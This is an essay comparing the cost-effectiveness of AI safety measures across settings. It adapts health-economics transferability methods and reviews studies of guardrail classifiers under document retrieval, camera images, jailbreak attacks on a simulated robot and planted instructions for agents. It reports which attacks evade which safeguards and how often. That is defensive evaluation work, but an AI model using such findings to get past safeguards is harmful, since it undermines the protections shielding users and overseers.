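# Comparing the cost-effectiveness of AI safety measures across laboratories, sectors and deployment settings

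## What is being compared, and why the setting matters

Comparing the cost-effectiveness of AI safety measures means working out which measures reduce the most harm from AI for a given sum. Donors in global health have had such comparisons for years from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes estimates of what a donation to a particular charity achieves. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anybody did the same for AI safety. He had in mind estimates such as that giving $10 million to a particular organisation lowers the risk of human extinction from AI by between 0.01% and 0.1%. Michael Dickens replied that nobody did this with anything like GiveWell's rigour. An estimator would have to make up several inputs, readers would disagree about them, and changing any one of them would change the answer a lot.

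Laboratories and firms face the same question on a smaller scale. A laboratory must choose between spending its next million on a better filter for its chatbot and spending it on tighter limits on what its coding agent may access. A bank that buys the same model would like to use the laboratory's cost-effectiveness figures instead of producing its own. Whether it can safely do so depends on how specific those figures are to the laboratory's circumstances.

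A safety measure is anything somebody pays for to reduce harm from AI, such as a filter on a model's output, a research grant or a standard. A safeguard is a safety measure that acts on a running system, such as a classifier (a program, often a language model, that flags harmful requests or answers), a permission limit on an AI agent, or a person who reviews decisions before they take effect. The setting is the circumstances in which somebody uses the measure: the developer, the model, the sector, the form of access, the users and attackers, and the safeguards already present. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, call much the same things "context", and also include the features of the organisation and its social and political surroundings.

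Cost-effectiveness is harm averted, or another stated benefit, per unit of cost, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Health economists usually invert this and report cost per unit of benefit. *Thresholds for the cost–effectiveness of interventions* (Marseille, Larson and colleagues, 2014) defines the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio as the difference in cost between two options divided by the difference in their effects, with effects measured in the same units. A ranking table, which health economists call a "league table", lists options in order of that ratio. A planner with a fixed budget starts at the top, where a unit of benefit costs least, and funds each option in turn until the money runs out.

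For this to work, the ratio has to be marginal, meaning that it measures the effect of the next dollar and not the average effect of all dollars spent so far. The two can differ greatly. Marseille and colleagues reproduce a table of HIV programmes for a region of Africa, in which programmes are added step by step to form one large package. The full package costs 7,483 million international dollars a year (a unit that adjusts for local prices) and averts the loss of 34.4 million years of healthy life, at an average of about 218 dollars per year of healthy life. The first item, a mass media campaign, costs 3 dollars per year of healthy life, while the last, second-line drugs, costs 5,175.

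This is partly because each new measure has less harm left to prevent. In *Designing an optimal HIV programme for South Africa*, Chiu, Johnson and colleagues (2017) estimated the cost-effectiveness of 16 interventions, first each alone against the existing programme, as in a conventional league table, and then each on top of the better ones already chosen. The cost per life-year saved was on average 437% higher by the second method, because an intervention cannot save life-years that others have already saved. The same problem arises in AI because developers deliberately layer safeguards. A classifier placed behind a model that already refuses most harmful requests has little left to catch.

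### Three kinds of measure, and who compares them

Safeguards are the easiest kind of safety measure to price, because a system's owner can switch one on, see what it blocks and read the computing bill. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, includes two groups of safeguards among its protective measures. The first is detection and intervention, which covers filters, classifiers and human review of flagged output. The second is access control, which covers identity checks, staged release and limits on what a model may do.

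Research and engineering projects prevent incidents indirectly. They include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, since that work is finished before anyone uses the model, and grants for research that may fail. The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, has more than £27 million and typically gives a project between £50,000 and £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. It funds research in subjects such as cryptography and game theory, which can prevent incidents only if it succeeds and somebody then builds the results into a system.

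Field-building and policy work is even less directly connected to harm. It funds training, public attention, standards and laws, which influence what other people later do. Marcus Abramovitch and a co-author from the funding platform Manifund tried to estimate the cost-effectiveness of one part of this work, outreach videos, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, and complained that such calculations are rare in AI safety. The outputs of the three kinds of measure (blocked requests, papers, viewers) have no common unit. Anyone who ranks a classifier against a fellowship programme must first convert both into harm averted, and for the fellowship, nearly all of the estimate depends on that conversion.

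The options available depend on who is making the comparison. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers choose safeguards to suit the form of deployment, the likely attackers, their own resources and the risk they are willing to accept. Firms that deploy another company's model also have to decide how much authority to give it. In the economic model of *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a more capable system can have fewer profitable uses if a firm's governance lags behind the system's capability, because the burden of securing it then grows faster than the gain in productivity.

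Philanthropists consider a wider range of options. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) names the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among those who fund research into catastrophic risk. Some funders now compare organisations explicitly at the margin. On Lightcone Commons, a platform that expects to grant about $20 million in its first round, participants draw a curve for each applicant to show how much they value each further dollar it receives (thezvi, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, 2026). Governments also fund research, and they write rules that determine what others must buy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes responsibility for AI agents as spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source communities, so whoever pays for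 a safeguard may not have the data on how well it works.

### What goes into an estimate

An estimate for any of these measures breaks down into five terms:

harm averted per dollar = (baseline risk × severity × relative effect × adoption) ÷ cost

Baseline risk here is the number of incidents expected each year in a setting without the measure. Severity is the harm one incident does. Ziosi and colleagues note that safety standards already define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Relative effect is the share of the baseline risk that the measure removes where people use it. Adoption is the share of the baseline risk that arises where people use the measure, not the share of users who have it. If 95% of users keep a filter and the other 5% include everyone with bad intentions, adoption by this definition is close to zero. Cost covers computing, staff time, delay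 and lost usefulness, including harmless requests that a safeguard wrongly blocks.

All five terms can change from one setting to the next. On a hosted chat service, the developer runs the model on its own machines and can put every request through a classifier, so adoption is nearly complete. Cost depends on traffic and on the type of classifier. Prompting a general language model to act as the classifier is simple to set up, but the cost and delay grow with every request. A purpose-trained classifier takes longer to build but is cheaper to run, and a linear probe, which reads the model's internal activations, is cheaper still, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Two services can report very different unit costs for "a classifier". The relative effect depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025)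 found that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. If the attempts were independent, that would be about 7% per attempt, so the same defence would look excellent in a service that bans people after one attempt and mediocre in one that does not.

An agent with tools can run code, send messages or edit files, and it does much of its harm through actions rather than text. Permission limits and sandboxing (confining the agent to an environment where it cannot touch anything important) directly address that harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by an international group of experts, describes sandboxing as effective but not always usable, because some tasks require the agent to act on the outside world. Its main drawback is therefore lost usefulness, which is not counted in computing expenses. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* lists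 least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs, among ten principles for managing agents, but notes that the evidence behind them varies considerably in maturity.

Once a developer has released a model's weights for download, it can no longer make anyone run a filter. Safeguards trained into the model remain in the released weights, but users may be able to remove them. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid "unlearning", a technique for removing dangerous knowledge after training. Filtering the training data seems harder to undo. Data filtering might add little protection to a chat service that already has a good classifier, but it may be most of the protection a developer can give downloadable weights. Responsible firms that build on the weights can add their own classifiers to protect their customers, but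 these don't stop people who download the model to misuse it.

Inside a laboratory, the users are known staff, so misuse by strangers makes up less of the baseline risk, and misbehaviour by the model makes up more. Some staff may also need a version with weaker refusals for safety research. A filter against dangerous questions would hinder that research, whereas limits on what the model can access would still work if other safeguards failed.

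Hospitals and banks differ from other settings most in how severe failures can be and in how strong the case is for human review. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that the same action can be a nuisance in one place and a catastrophe in another, giving the example of a robot that spills water in a laboratory or in the home of a person who needs assistance (*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, 2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats human oversight as important in finance and healthcare but often impractical in chat applications with millions of users. Reviewers also tend to trust the system more than they should, which lowers the relative effect of review even where it is affordable. A classifier that blocks legitimate medical questions is a small irritation on a general chatbot but a serious problem on a hospital ward.

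### An invented example

The following figures are invented. A company runs a chat service with 200 serious incidents a year and an agent service with 40. It can buy a classifier, permission limits, or both, for either service. Every incident counts equally, and any measure the company buys is fully adopted.

| Setting and measure | Incidents without it | Share prevented | Incidents averted | Cost | Cost per incident averted |
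|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat: classifier | 200 | 60% | 120 | $3.0m | $25,000 |
| Chat: permission limits | 200 | 5% | 10 | $1.0m | $100,000 |
| Agent: classifier | 40 | 10% | 4 | $0.4m | $100,000 |
| Agent: permission limits | 40 | 70% | 28 | $0.7m | $25,000 |
| Pooled: classifier | 240 | 52% | 124 | $3.4m | about $27,400 |
| Pooled: permission limits | 240 | 16% | 38 | $1.7m | about $44,700 |

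The classifier is four times as cost-effective as permission limits on the chat service and a quarter as cost-effective on the agent service. Pooling the results ranks it first for both, because 120 of the 124 incidents it averts are on chat, the larger service. A company that followed the pooled ranking and bought the classifier for both services would spend $3.4 million and avert 124 incidents. If it used the classifier on chat and permission limits on the agent, it would spend $3.7 million and avert 148. The extra $300,000 would avert 24 more incidents at $12,500 each, half the lowest cost per incident in the table.

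The pooled order also depends on how much harm each type of incident does. Suppose an agent incident, such as a wiped database, does ten times the harm of a chat incident and is counted as ten chat incidents. Pooled across services, the classifier then costs about $21,300 per chat-equivalent incident averted, and the permission limits cost about $5,900. The order within each service stays the same, but the pooled order now puts the limits first everywhere, which is wrong for the chat service.

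### Three claims that are easy to run together

At a minimum, an analyst should be able to compare estimates within one setting. If two safeguards act on the same incidents, baseline risk and severity are the same for both, so the comparison depends only on relative effect, adoption and cost. The estimates must still share units, a starting point and a method of counting costs. Health economists do not take comparability for granted even within one setting. Because differences in method had raised doubts about league tables in general, *Can cost-effectiveness results be combined into a coherent league table?* (Wilson, Davies and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the published studies for a single country, New Zealand, could be combined in one.

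A stronger claim is that estimates from different settings become comparable after adjustment, but the invented company shows how an adjustment can go wrong. An analyst who knows only the chat results might correct for the agent service's 40 incidents and its lower price, keep the 60% effect, and predict 24 incidents averted for $0.4 million, or about $16,700 each. The true figure is $100,000. The adjustment makes the classifier look better than permission limits in the agent service, where it is worse, because it corrects the terms that are easy to observe and leaves out the change in relative effect, which was the largest. Adjustment methods exist, but they need evidence about the relative effect, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* names the limited evidence on how safeguards perform across diverse real uses as a key challenge for policymakers.

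The strongest claim is that one ranking holds for all settings. The claim about adjustment does not imply this, because perfectly adjusting the invented figures gives two correct rankings in opposite orders. A ranking could also hold across settings even if the figures themselves do not carry over. In the South African study, costs per life-year rose more than fivefold on average between the two methods, but the order of the interventions stayed broadly the same. Health economists publish some rankings that cover many countries. *Ranking 93 health interventions for low- and middle-income countries by cost-effectiveness* presents its ranking as a reference point for budgets, to be considered alongside sustainability, equity and affordability.

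How well such a table applies in other settings depends on the gaps between its entries and on how much the terms vary. In Marseille and colleagues' figures for Zambia, bednets against malaria cost 29 international dollars per year of healthy life and antiretroviral therapy for HIV costs 963, so their relative cost-effectiveness would have to change by a factor of 33 before they swapped places. Their third figure, for syphilis screening in pregnancy, ranges from saving money to costing 127 dollars, depending on the setting. Screening therefore ranks above bednets in some settings and below them in others, so no single table can rank it correctly for all of them.

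## When an estimate from one setting holds in another

Few countries can afford to evaluate every new treatment from scratch, so health agencies often work from studies done abroad. *Transferability of Economic Evaluations Across Jurisdictions* (Drummond, Barbieri, Cook and colleagues, 2009), written for a task force of the International Society for Pharmacoeconomics and Outcomes Research (ISPOR), recommends two ways to do this. Analysts can estimate a result for each country statistically if they have individual patients' records from a trial in several countries. Otherwise, they can take a foreign study's decision model (a set of equations for how a disease develops under each treatment) and replace its inputs with local ones.

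The task force called a study "generalisable" if other countries can apply its results unchanged, and "transferable" if they can adapt them. García-Mochón, Rovira Forns and Espin (2021) adopt these definitions in *Cost transferability problems in economic evaluation*. They think results are rarely generalisable, because the two countries would have to be alike in everything that affects the result. Most of the practical work is therefore deciding which inputs to replace.

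### Which inputs health economists replace

Barbieri, Drummond and colleagues (2010), in *What Do International Pharmacoeconomic Guidelines Say about Economic Data Transferability?*, compared 27 sets of national guidelines. The guidelines uniformly rated baseline risk and unit costs as poorly transferable and treatment effects as highly transferable. They differed on resource use, such as days spent in hospital, which 63% rated poorly transferable. They also differed on utilities, the weights that convert different states of health into one unit, which 45% rated poorly transferable.

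For example, a hypothetical drug might halve the risk of a heart attack and cost $1,000 per patient. In a country where 10 in 100 patients would otherwise have a heart attack, treating 100 patients averts five heart attacks, at $20,000 each. In a country where only 2 in 100 would have one, the same spending averts one, at $100,000. The drug halves the risk in both countries, so an analyst in the second needs only local figures for risk and price to correct the estimate. The French guideline, as García-Mochón and colleagues describe it, follows this logic. Analysts must use French data for the costs of an intervention, should preferably do so for quality of life, and may generally use foreign data for relative risks.

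Analysts follow the advice on prices more closely than the advice on other inputs. *Reviewing Transferability in Economic Evaluations Originating from Eastern Europe* covers 23 studies. Of these, 22 used local unit costs and only one clearly used local utilities.

Health economists have some doubts about the working assumption that a treatment's effect carries over from one setting to another. In *Challenges faced in transferring economic evaluations to middle income countries*, Drummond, Augustovski and colleagues (2015) interviewed officials in 12 countries, who considered treatment effects more transferable than prices. The researchers thought the point needed more study, because a drug may work better or worse where the surrounding health care is different. Drugs also tend to do better in trials than in ordinary practice, where doctors diagnose less carefully and patients take their pills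 less reliably.

The officials said that differences in the standard of care were among the main obstacles to using foreign studies. A trial measures how much better a new drug is than whatever the control group receives. If doctors in another country already prescribe something else, the trial doesn't measure the drug's benefit there. Analysts can sometimes estimate that benefit with a network meta-analysis, which compares two treatments indirectly by using trials of each against a third, but this adds uncertainty.

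### Pooling results from several countries

A trial that runs in several countries at once should make it easier to apply its estimates in each of them, since every country contributes patients. *Economic Evaluation alongside Multinational Studies* (Oppong, Jowett and Roberts, 2015) reviewed 44 economic evaluations of such trials. In 39 of them, the analysts fully pooled the data, combining treatment effects and resource use from all the countries. In only one study did they test whether pooling was appropriate. Most of the analysts who did not fully pool used data only from the country or group of countries they were interested in, which avoids mixing dissimilar places but leaves fewer patients to analyze.

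Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. It estimates the effect in each country as a weighted average of that country's own result and the result for all countries:

estimate for a country = w × own result + (1 − w) × overall average

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the country's own result, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across countries. When a country has few patients, s is large and the estimate relies more on the other countries. Suppose a drug prevents 60% of relapses on average and 40% in one country, and that true effects vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the country's standard error is 20 points, w is 0.2 and the estimate is 56%. If the standard error is 5 points, w is 0.8 and the estimate is 44%.

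The ISPOR task force recommended hierarchical models, which estimate costs and effects together. According to Oppong and colleagues, only one of the 44 studies used such a method to estimate results for separate countries, and those results were not published.

Partial pooling assumes exchangeability, meaning that before seeing the data, an analyst has no reason to expect a better result in one country than in another. Critics object that countries differ systematically rather than at random, and the same objection applies to AI. For the invented company's classifier, partial pooling would raise the agent service's estimate from 10% towards the 60% for chat, even though the agent figure is lower for a known reason. It would make more sense to pool the agent service with other agent services, or to include the known differences in the statistical model and pool only the remaining variation.

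Boehler and Lord (2016), in *Mind the Gap!*, applied the second approach to 2,094 published cost-effectiveness estimates for statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, from 67 studies covering 23 countries. They adjusted for patients, prices and some of the studies' methods. In two versions of their model, differences between countries accounted for 14% to 19% of the remaining variation. The share was below 1% in a third version, which assigned the results of multinational studies to the individual countries. Most of the variation lay within and between studies, and choices such as the discount rate (how much less a future cost or benefit counts than a present one) clearly affected the estimates.

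This evidence for transfer is partly circular. Of the 67 studies, 61 used decision models, and Boehler and Lord warn that similar results in different countries may only show that health economists borrow from one another. If modellers in ten countries all assume that the same foreign trial applies at home, their estimates will agree whether or not the assumption is true.

### Objections to ranking tables

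A further problem with ranking tables is that their compilers usually take the rows from studies that other people designed for other purposes. Mason, Drummond and Torrance (1993), in *Some guidelines on the use of cost effectiveness league tables*, went back to the sources of a well-known British table that ranked 21 treatments by cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by how healthy it is. Six studies supplied all the figures except the one for a form of dialysis.

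The studies dated from 1982 to 1989, and the compiler had updated the prices without accounting for later changes in medical practice. Some studies compared a treatment with doing nothing, some with a minimal treatment, and some with offering an existing service to fewer people. One study, the source of three figures for neurosurgery, did not discount future benefits, while most of the others discounted them at 5% a year. This difference can change the ranking, because 30 years of benefit count as only about 15 when discounted at 5%. For a patient who gains 30 years, the £240 per QALY listed for surgery after a head injury would nearly double. Surgery would then cost more per QALY than a family doctor's advice to stop smoking, which the table listed just below it at £270.

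Single figures also hid large uncertainties. The table had two rows for erythropoietin, a drug for anaemia in dialysis patients. It cost £54,380 per QALY if it reduced deaths by 10%, and £126,290 if it did not lengthen life. A reader who saw only one of these rows would not know how much the cost estimate depended on an assumption about survival.

In *The Paradox of League Tables*, Caro, Klittich and Jackson object to the very concept of a league table because the listed ratios do not compare the treatment in the table with the one a decision-maker is considering. Ten years after Mason and colleagues wrote, *Cost-Effectiveness League Tables* (2003) reported that tables still often mixed comparators, discount rates and time horizons.

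One response is for every study to use the same discount rate, kind of comparator and rules about which costs to count, so that differences in method no longer affect the ranking. To support this, several governments and research groups have published manuals and standard lists of unit costs, including in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany and Thailand. Mason and colleagues also suggest limiting a table to treatments for one condition or one group of patients, where the underlying studies are more alike, and showing ranges instead of single figures.

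Cost-effectiveness can differ between places even when analysts use the same methods. Mason and colleagues cite a comparison of one drug in four countries that used identical methods. The drug cost 36% more in the United States than in the three European countries, yet it was more cost-effective there because it reduced spending on other care, such as surgery, which was also more expensive there. An analyst who adjusted a European estimate only for the drug's higher American price would have wrongly concluded that the drug was less cost-effective in the United States.

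The other reply is that planners will compare treatments with or without a table. Mason and colleagues thought that informal comparisons would probably do more harm than formal ones, whose faults a reader can at least find and correct. *Cost-effectiveness league tables* (Drummond, Torrance and Mason, 1993), by the same three researchers, concludes that tables are useful if decision-makers can judge how relevant and reliable the evidence is for their own setting. Judging this requires much fuller reporting than a list of ratios.

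This defence is reasonable, and it applies to AI too, but a ranking table of AI safety measures would rest on less comparable estimates than the British one. Health economists at least shared a unit, the QALY, and a usual discount rate. Two AI laboratories might both report that a classifier prevents 60% of incidents, even though one tested it on a model with no other safeguards and the other on a model that already refuses most harmful requests. They might also count different costs, with one including false refusals and the other only computing.

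### The transport formula

If the relative effect also differs between settings, replacing the baseline risk and the prices is not enough. Health agencies face this problem when they rely on foreign data. *Transportability of nonlocal real-world evidence and its relevance to health technology assessment* describes cases in which submissions to the Canadian and British agencies use such data because local data are missing, particularly for rare diseases.

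Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, two computer scientists who study causal inference, worked out the conditions under which a causal effect measured in one population can be calculated for another. In the simplest case, the effect in the new setting is the effect within each type of case, weighted by how common that type is there:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over every type z

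The asterisk marks the new setting. The outcome is y, and "do(x)" means that somebody deliberately applies the measure x, as in an experiment, rather than observing who already uses it. The first term on the right comes from the original test and is the probability of the outcome among cases of type z when the measure is applied. The second is the share of cases in the new setting that are of type z.

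For a safeguard, it is often easier to work with the relative effect. The weights then have to be shares of the harm that would occur without the safeguard:

relative effect in the new setting = Σ (relative effect for type z) × (share of baseline harm from type z in the new setting)

A hypothetical filter stops 60% of the harm from plain requests and 10% of the harm from requests that lead a model to use tools. Plain requests cause 90% of the harm in the developer's test but 30% in a customer's deployment.

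Test: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%

Deployment: 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%

If the filter costs $1 million and each setting would have 100 incidents without it, the cost per incident averted is about $18,200 in the test and $40,000 in the deployment, even though the filter and its price are the same. If another measure costs $30,000 per incident averted in both settings, the filter ranks above it in the test and below it in the deployment.

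An analyst can easily make the mistake of weighting relative effects by traffic instead of by harm. Suppose tool-using requests make up a quarter of the customer's traffic but are seven times as likely as plain ones to cause an incident. They then cause 70% of the harm. Weighting by traffic would give a relative effect of 47.5%, almost twice the true figure. To apply the formula to relative effects, the customer therefore needs to know how often each type of request leads to harm, as well as its share of traffic.

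The calculation depends on two assumptions. One is that the types capture every effect modifier (a feature of the setting that changes how well a measure works) whose frequency differs between the test and the deployment. Suppose the filter stops 60% of the harm from plain requests in English but only 20% in other languages. The test was entirely in English, so its data can't reveal this difference. If half of the harm from plain requests in the deployment comes from requests in other languages, the filter stops 40% of the harm from plain requests, and the overall effect is 19% instead of 25%.

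The other assumption, overlap, is that every type of case that matters in the new setting also occurred in the test. If the developer had tested only plain requests, it would have no evidence of how well the filter works on tool-using requests, which cause 70% of the customer's harm. Assuming the filter doesn't make anything worse, it could reduce the customer's total harm by anywhere from 18%, if it stops none of the harm from tool-using requests, to 88%, if it stops all of it.

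A little overlap does not help much. Suppose the developer tried 100 harmful requests, ten of them with tools, and the filter stopped one of the ten. The usual 95% confidence interval for the filter's true success rate on requests with tools would run from below 1% to about 45%. Even if the 60% for plain requests were exact, the effect in the deployment could be anywhere between about 18% and 49%. To make its results useful to customers, a developer should therefore test rare types of case far more often than they occur in its own traffic.

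### Attackers and new models

The formula assumes that the effect within each type stays the same from one setting to the next, which is a narrower version of the health economists' assumption that a treatment has the same effect in different settings. This is plausible for many drugs because human bodies work in much the same way everywhere and a condition such as a blocked artery does not adapt to treatment. There are exceptions, such as bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics. People who misuse AI, however, normally adapt to safety measures, and they can do so within an afternoon.

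In the earlier example of a deployment with 100 incidents, 30 come from plain requests and 70 from tool-using ones. The filter stops 18 of the first group and 7 of the second, or 25 in all. If half of the 18 people whose plain requests it blocked try again with tools, the filter stops 10% of these nine attempts, so about eight succeed and the filter averts about 17 incidents instead of 25. A test with a fixed list of harmful requests cannot detect this, because the list doesn't change when a request is blocked.

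Adaptation also makes estimates go out of date. Mason and colleagues worried about ranking tables that included studies several years old, which they described as past their "sell by" date. Once people share a way past a filter, the filter's relative effect can fall in every setting at once, including the one where the developer measured it.

Developers also replace their models within months, and a safeguard may depend on the model it protects. A linear probe is the clearest example, because developers have to retrain it for each new model. A separate classifier can stay in place when the model changes, but its relative effect may change. Suppose a service receives 100 harmful requests, 80 obvious and 20 disguised, and the classifier catches 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the disguised ones. If the model refuses none of the requests itself, the classifier stops 76 of the 100.

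The developer then releases a model that refuses 90% of the obvious requests and 10% of the disguised ones by itself. Now 26 harmful requests get past the model, and 18 of them are disguised. The classifier stops about 11 of the 26, or 42%. An analyst who followed the health guidelines would lower the baseline risk to 26, keep the relative effect at 76%, and predict that the classifier would stop about 20. The requests that get past a good model are the hardest to recognise, so the classifier has fewer requests to stop and stops a smaller share of them. This is the AI version of the problem with standards of care, and it can arise every time a developer releases a new model.

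*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar view of trials that measure how AI affects its users by randomly assigning people to work with or without it. It warns that a result from one model version, a narrow task and participants who know AI well may not hold for other models, tasks or users, and it advises treating a single study as evidence about one specific configuration. The trials don't concern safeguards, but generalizing is probably harder for safeguards because attackers, unlike the participants in these trials, try to defeat the thing being tested.

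### What AI can take from health economics

The guidelines' advice on baseline risk and costs applies to AI with little change. Their advice on treatment effects needs the most revision.

| Input in health | How the 27 guidelines rated its transferability | Counterpart for an AI safeguard | Where an analyst should get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | Low | Incidents expected without the safeguard | Local records and tests |
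| Unit costs | Low | Price of computing, or of an hour of human review | Local prices |
| Resource use | Low in 63% of cases | Computing and review time per million requests | Local traffic, or another service with similar traffic |
| Utilities | Low in 45% of cases | How much worse one type of incident is than another | A shared scale, if organisations can agree on one |
| Treatment effect | High | Relative effect | Recent tests, separately for each type of case, with the same model and existing safeguards |

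Reporting quantities separately from prices would be an easy improvement. Most of the health guidelines recommend it, but authors often don't do it. García-Mochón and colleagues cite a review in which only 8 of 79 papers scored highly for the transferability of their costs. Another company can do little with a laboratory's report that a classifier costs $3 million a year. If the laboratory also reports the computing used per million requests and the share of requests that go to human reviewers, the other company can estimate its own cost using its own traffic and wages.

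A safeguard's relative effect is most likely to hold in another setting when nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard and it does not depend on how a particular model behaves. A permission limit that prevents an agent from deleting a database protects against careless mistakes in much the same way at a bank as at a retailer. It should also keep working when the model changes, unless the new model can find a way around it. The relative effect is least likely to hold for filters against determined attackers. Safeguards against accidental misuse of a chatbot fall in between, because the users don't adapt but the model still changes.

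Mason and colleagues suggest that readers of a ranking table ask whether a treatment would be as successful in their own setting, whether the comparison is the relevant one, and whether the costs would be similar. A bank considering a laboratory's figures for a classifier can ask the same questions. It can compare the costs with its own accounts, and judge whether the comparison is relevant by checking which safeguards were already running in the laboratory's test. To judge whether the classifier would be as successful, it needs the laboratory's results for each type of request and an estimate of how much harm each type would cause at the bank. If the laboratory never tested the type that would cause most of the bank's harm, adjusting the laboratory's figures cannot supply the missing result, and the bank should pay for a small test of its own before relying on the laboratory's ranking.

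## Controlled tests of the same safeguard in different settings

If a bank tests a laboratory's classifier on its own traffic and gets a worse result than the laboratory did, it will not know why, because the model, the users and the requests all differ. A controlled test changes one factor at a time. Researchers can keep a safeguard fixed and change one feature of its setting, or run several safeguards in one setting. Running the same set of safeguards in two settings shows directly whether they rank in the same order in both.

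### What the safeguard can see

Many company chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search a collection of documents and attach the results to the user's question before the model answers. A classifier that checks the question may then read the documents too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless documents change the classifier's verdict. The five classifiers tested were three versions of Llama Guard, which Meta built for this job, and two general models from OpenAI, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. Each classified 6,795 harmful requests from seven public test sets, first without documents and then with five Wikipedia passages attached.

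The requests were equally harmful both times, so the verdicts should have stayed the same. On average, 10.9% of them changed, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing 24% of its verdicts. About 90% of those changes were from right to wrong, so its detection rate fell by roughly 19 percentage points. Attaching a single passage caused most of the instability, and attaching up to ten added little.

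The classifiers also judged answers that eight language models had written to these requests. Of these verdicts, 8.4% changed. The researchers checked 150 of the changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse. The classifiers' stability ranking differed from the one for requests, with GPT-oss-20B falling from second to last. Among the Llama Guards, version 3 was the most stable on requests and version 4 the least, and this order reversed on answers.

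She and colleagues then repeated the test with 1,569 harmless requests, most of which look suspicious. About 14% of the classifiers' verdicts changed, but only a third of the changes were for the worse. This is probably because ordinary encyclopedia text pushes a classifier towards "safe", whatever the request. A company that adds document search to its chatbot may therefore get less protection from the same classifier but also fewer false refusals, which changes both the benefit and the cost in its estimate. However, the study measures stability rather than accuracy, so a classifier that is consistently wrong would score well.

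Images had a similar effect on safeguards for robots. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six safeguards in twelve configurations on a simulated household robot. They gave the robot 300 safe tasks and 300 unsafe instructions disguised by five methods of attack. Two of the safeguards, Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard, are classifiers that can read text with or without the robot's camera image. When these classifiers checked the robot's plans, adding the image raised the share of attacks that got past Llama Guard from 44% to 66%, and past EMBGuard from 38% to 66%. It also lowered the share of safe tasks blocked, from 22% to 12% for Llama Guard and from 31% to 19% for EMBGuard. The researchers suspect that a picture of an ordinary kitchen outweighs the warning signs in the text.

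An agent may also need more information to act safely. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) wrote 24 cases in which a normally cautious action becomes the harmful one, with six each in incident response, data operations, finance and physical devices. In one, a process on a file server is writing unusual amounts of data. This fits a scheduled compression job, so an agent can reasonably log the event and wait for a person. Then a monitor shows that the process is encrypting thousands of files, as ransomware does, and waiting becomes the worst choice.

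Three safeguards received only the action the agent proposed: a filter for fixed text patterns, Llama Guard 4, and a language model applying a fixed company policy. They caught none of the 24 harmful actions, and the language model also wrongly flagged 6 of the 24 correct ones. A fourth safeguard, a language model that also received the current state of the system, caught all 24 harmful actions and flagged no correct ones. With a different language model, it still caught all 24 but flagged one correct action.

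Neither score is a forecast of real-world performance. The words "log and wait" are right in one version of a case and wrong in the other, so a safeguard that reads only those words cannot tell the two versions apart. The perfect score is an upper bound, as Choi and Kwon call it, because the fourth safeguard received the facts that decided each case, whereas a real monitor may be late, broken or missing.

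The comparison is more useful for showing how performance varies by type of case. The pattern filter caught all six openly destructive actions, while Llama Guard 4 caught three. The filter is probably the cheapest of the four safeguards, but it was useless on the other type of case. By the transport formula, its value to a firm depends on how much of the firm's harm comes from each type.

### The kind of attack and the kind of task

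An average over several attacks can hide large differences between them. In the robot benchmark, Llama Guard and EMBGuard look almost equal when they check an instruction's text before the robot starts planning. The table shows how often the robot, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its planning model, carried out the harmful act, and the share of harm each classifier removed.

| Attack | Harm with no safeguard | Harm with Llama Guard | Harm with EMBGuard | Share removed by Llama Guard | Share removed by EMBGuard |
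|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the request in harmless language | 32.4% | 24.8% | 16.4% | 24% | 49% |
| Automated, repeated revision of the request | 49.7% | 9.7% | 35.4% | 80% | 29% |
| Average of all five attacks | 47.7% | 20.1% | 19.7% | 58% | 59% |

EMBGuard is about twice as effective as Llama Guard against rewording, but Llama Guard is nearly three times as effective against repeated revision. Their average results give a firm no basis for choosing between them, but the right choice is clear if the firm knows which attack it faces. The automated attacks were optimised against planning models, not the safeguards, so an attacker who studied a particular safeguard would probably do better.

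Changing the robot's planning model made much less difference. Wang and colleagues ran the benchmark with GPT-4o and with DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, and the twelve configurations ranked in the same order with both when scored by the average of five measures of protection, usability and speed. This is the best evidence in these studies that a ranking can stay the same when the setting changes, though it comes from two models in one simulated household.

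The ranking is less stable across tasks. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested several safeguards, one at a time, on the same agent, again running on GPT-4o. They used two sets of computer tasks. OS-Harm contains office and system tasks in which the agent may meet planted instructions or make a dangerous mistake by itself. WASP contains website tasks with planted instructions only. The safeguards were a general safety prompt; a prompt listing detailed rules; HarmonyGuard, which reviews the agent's steps; and the paper's own method, SafePred, which predicts the consequences of each step.

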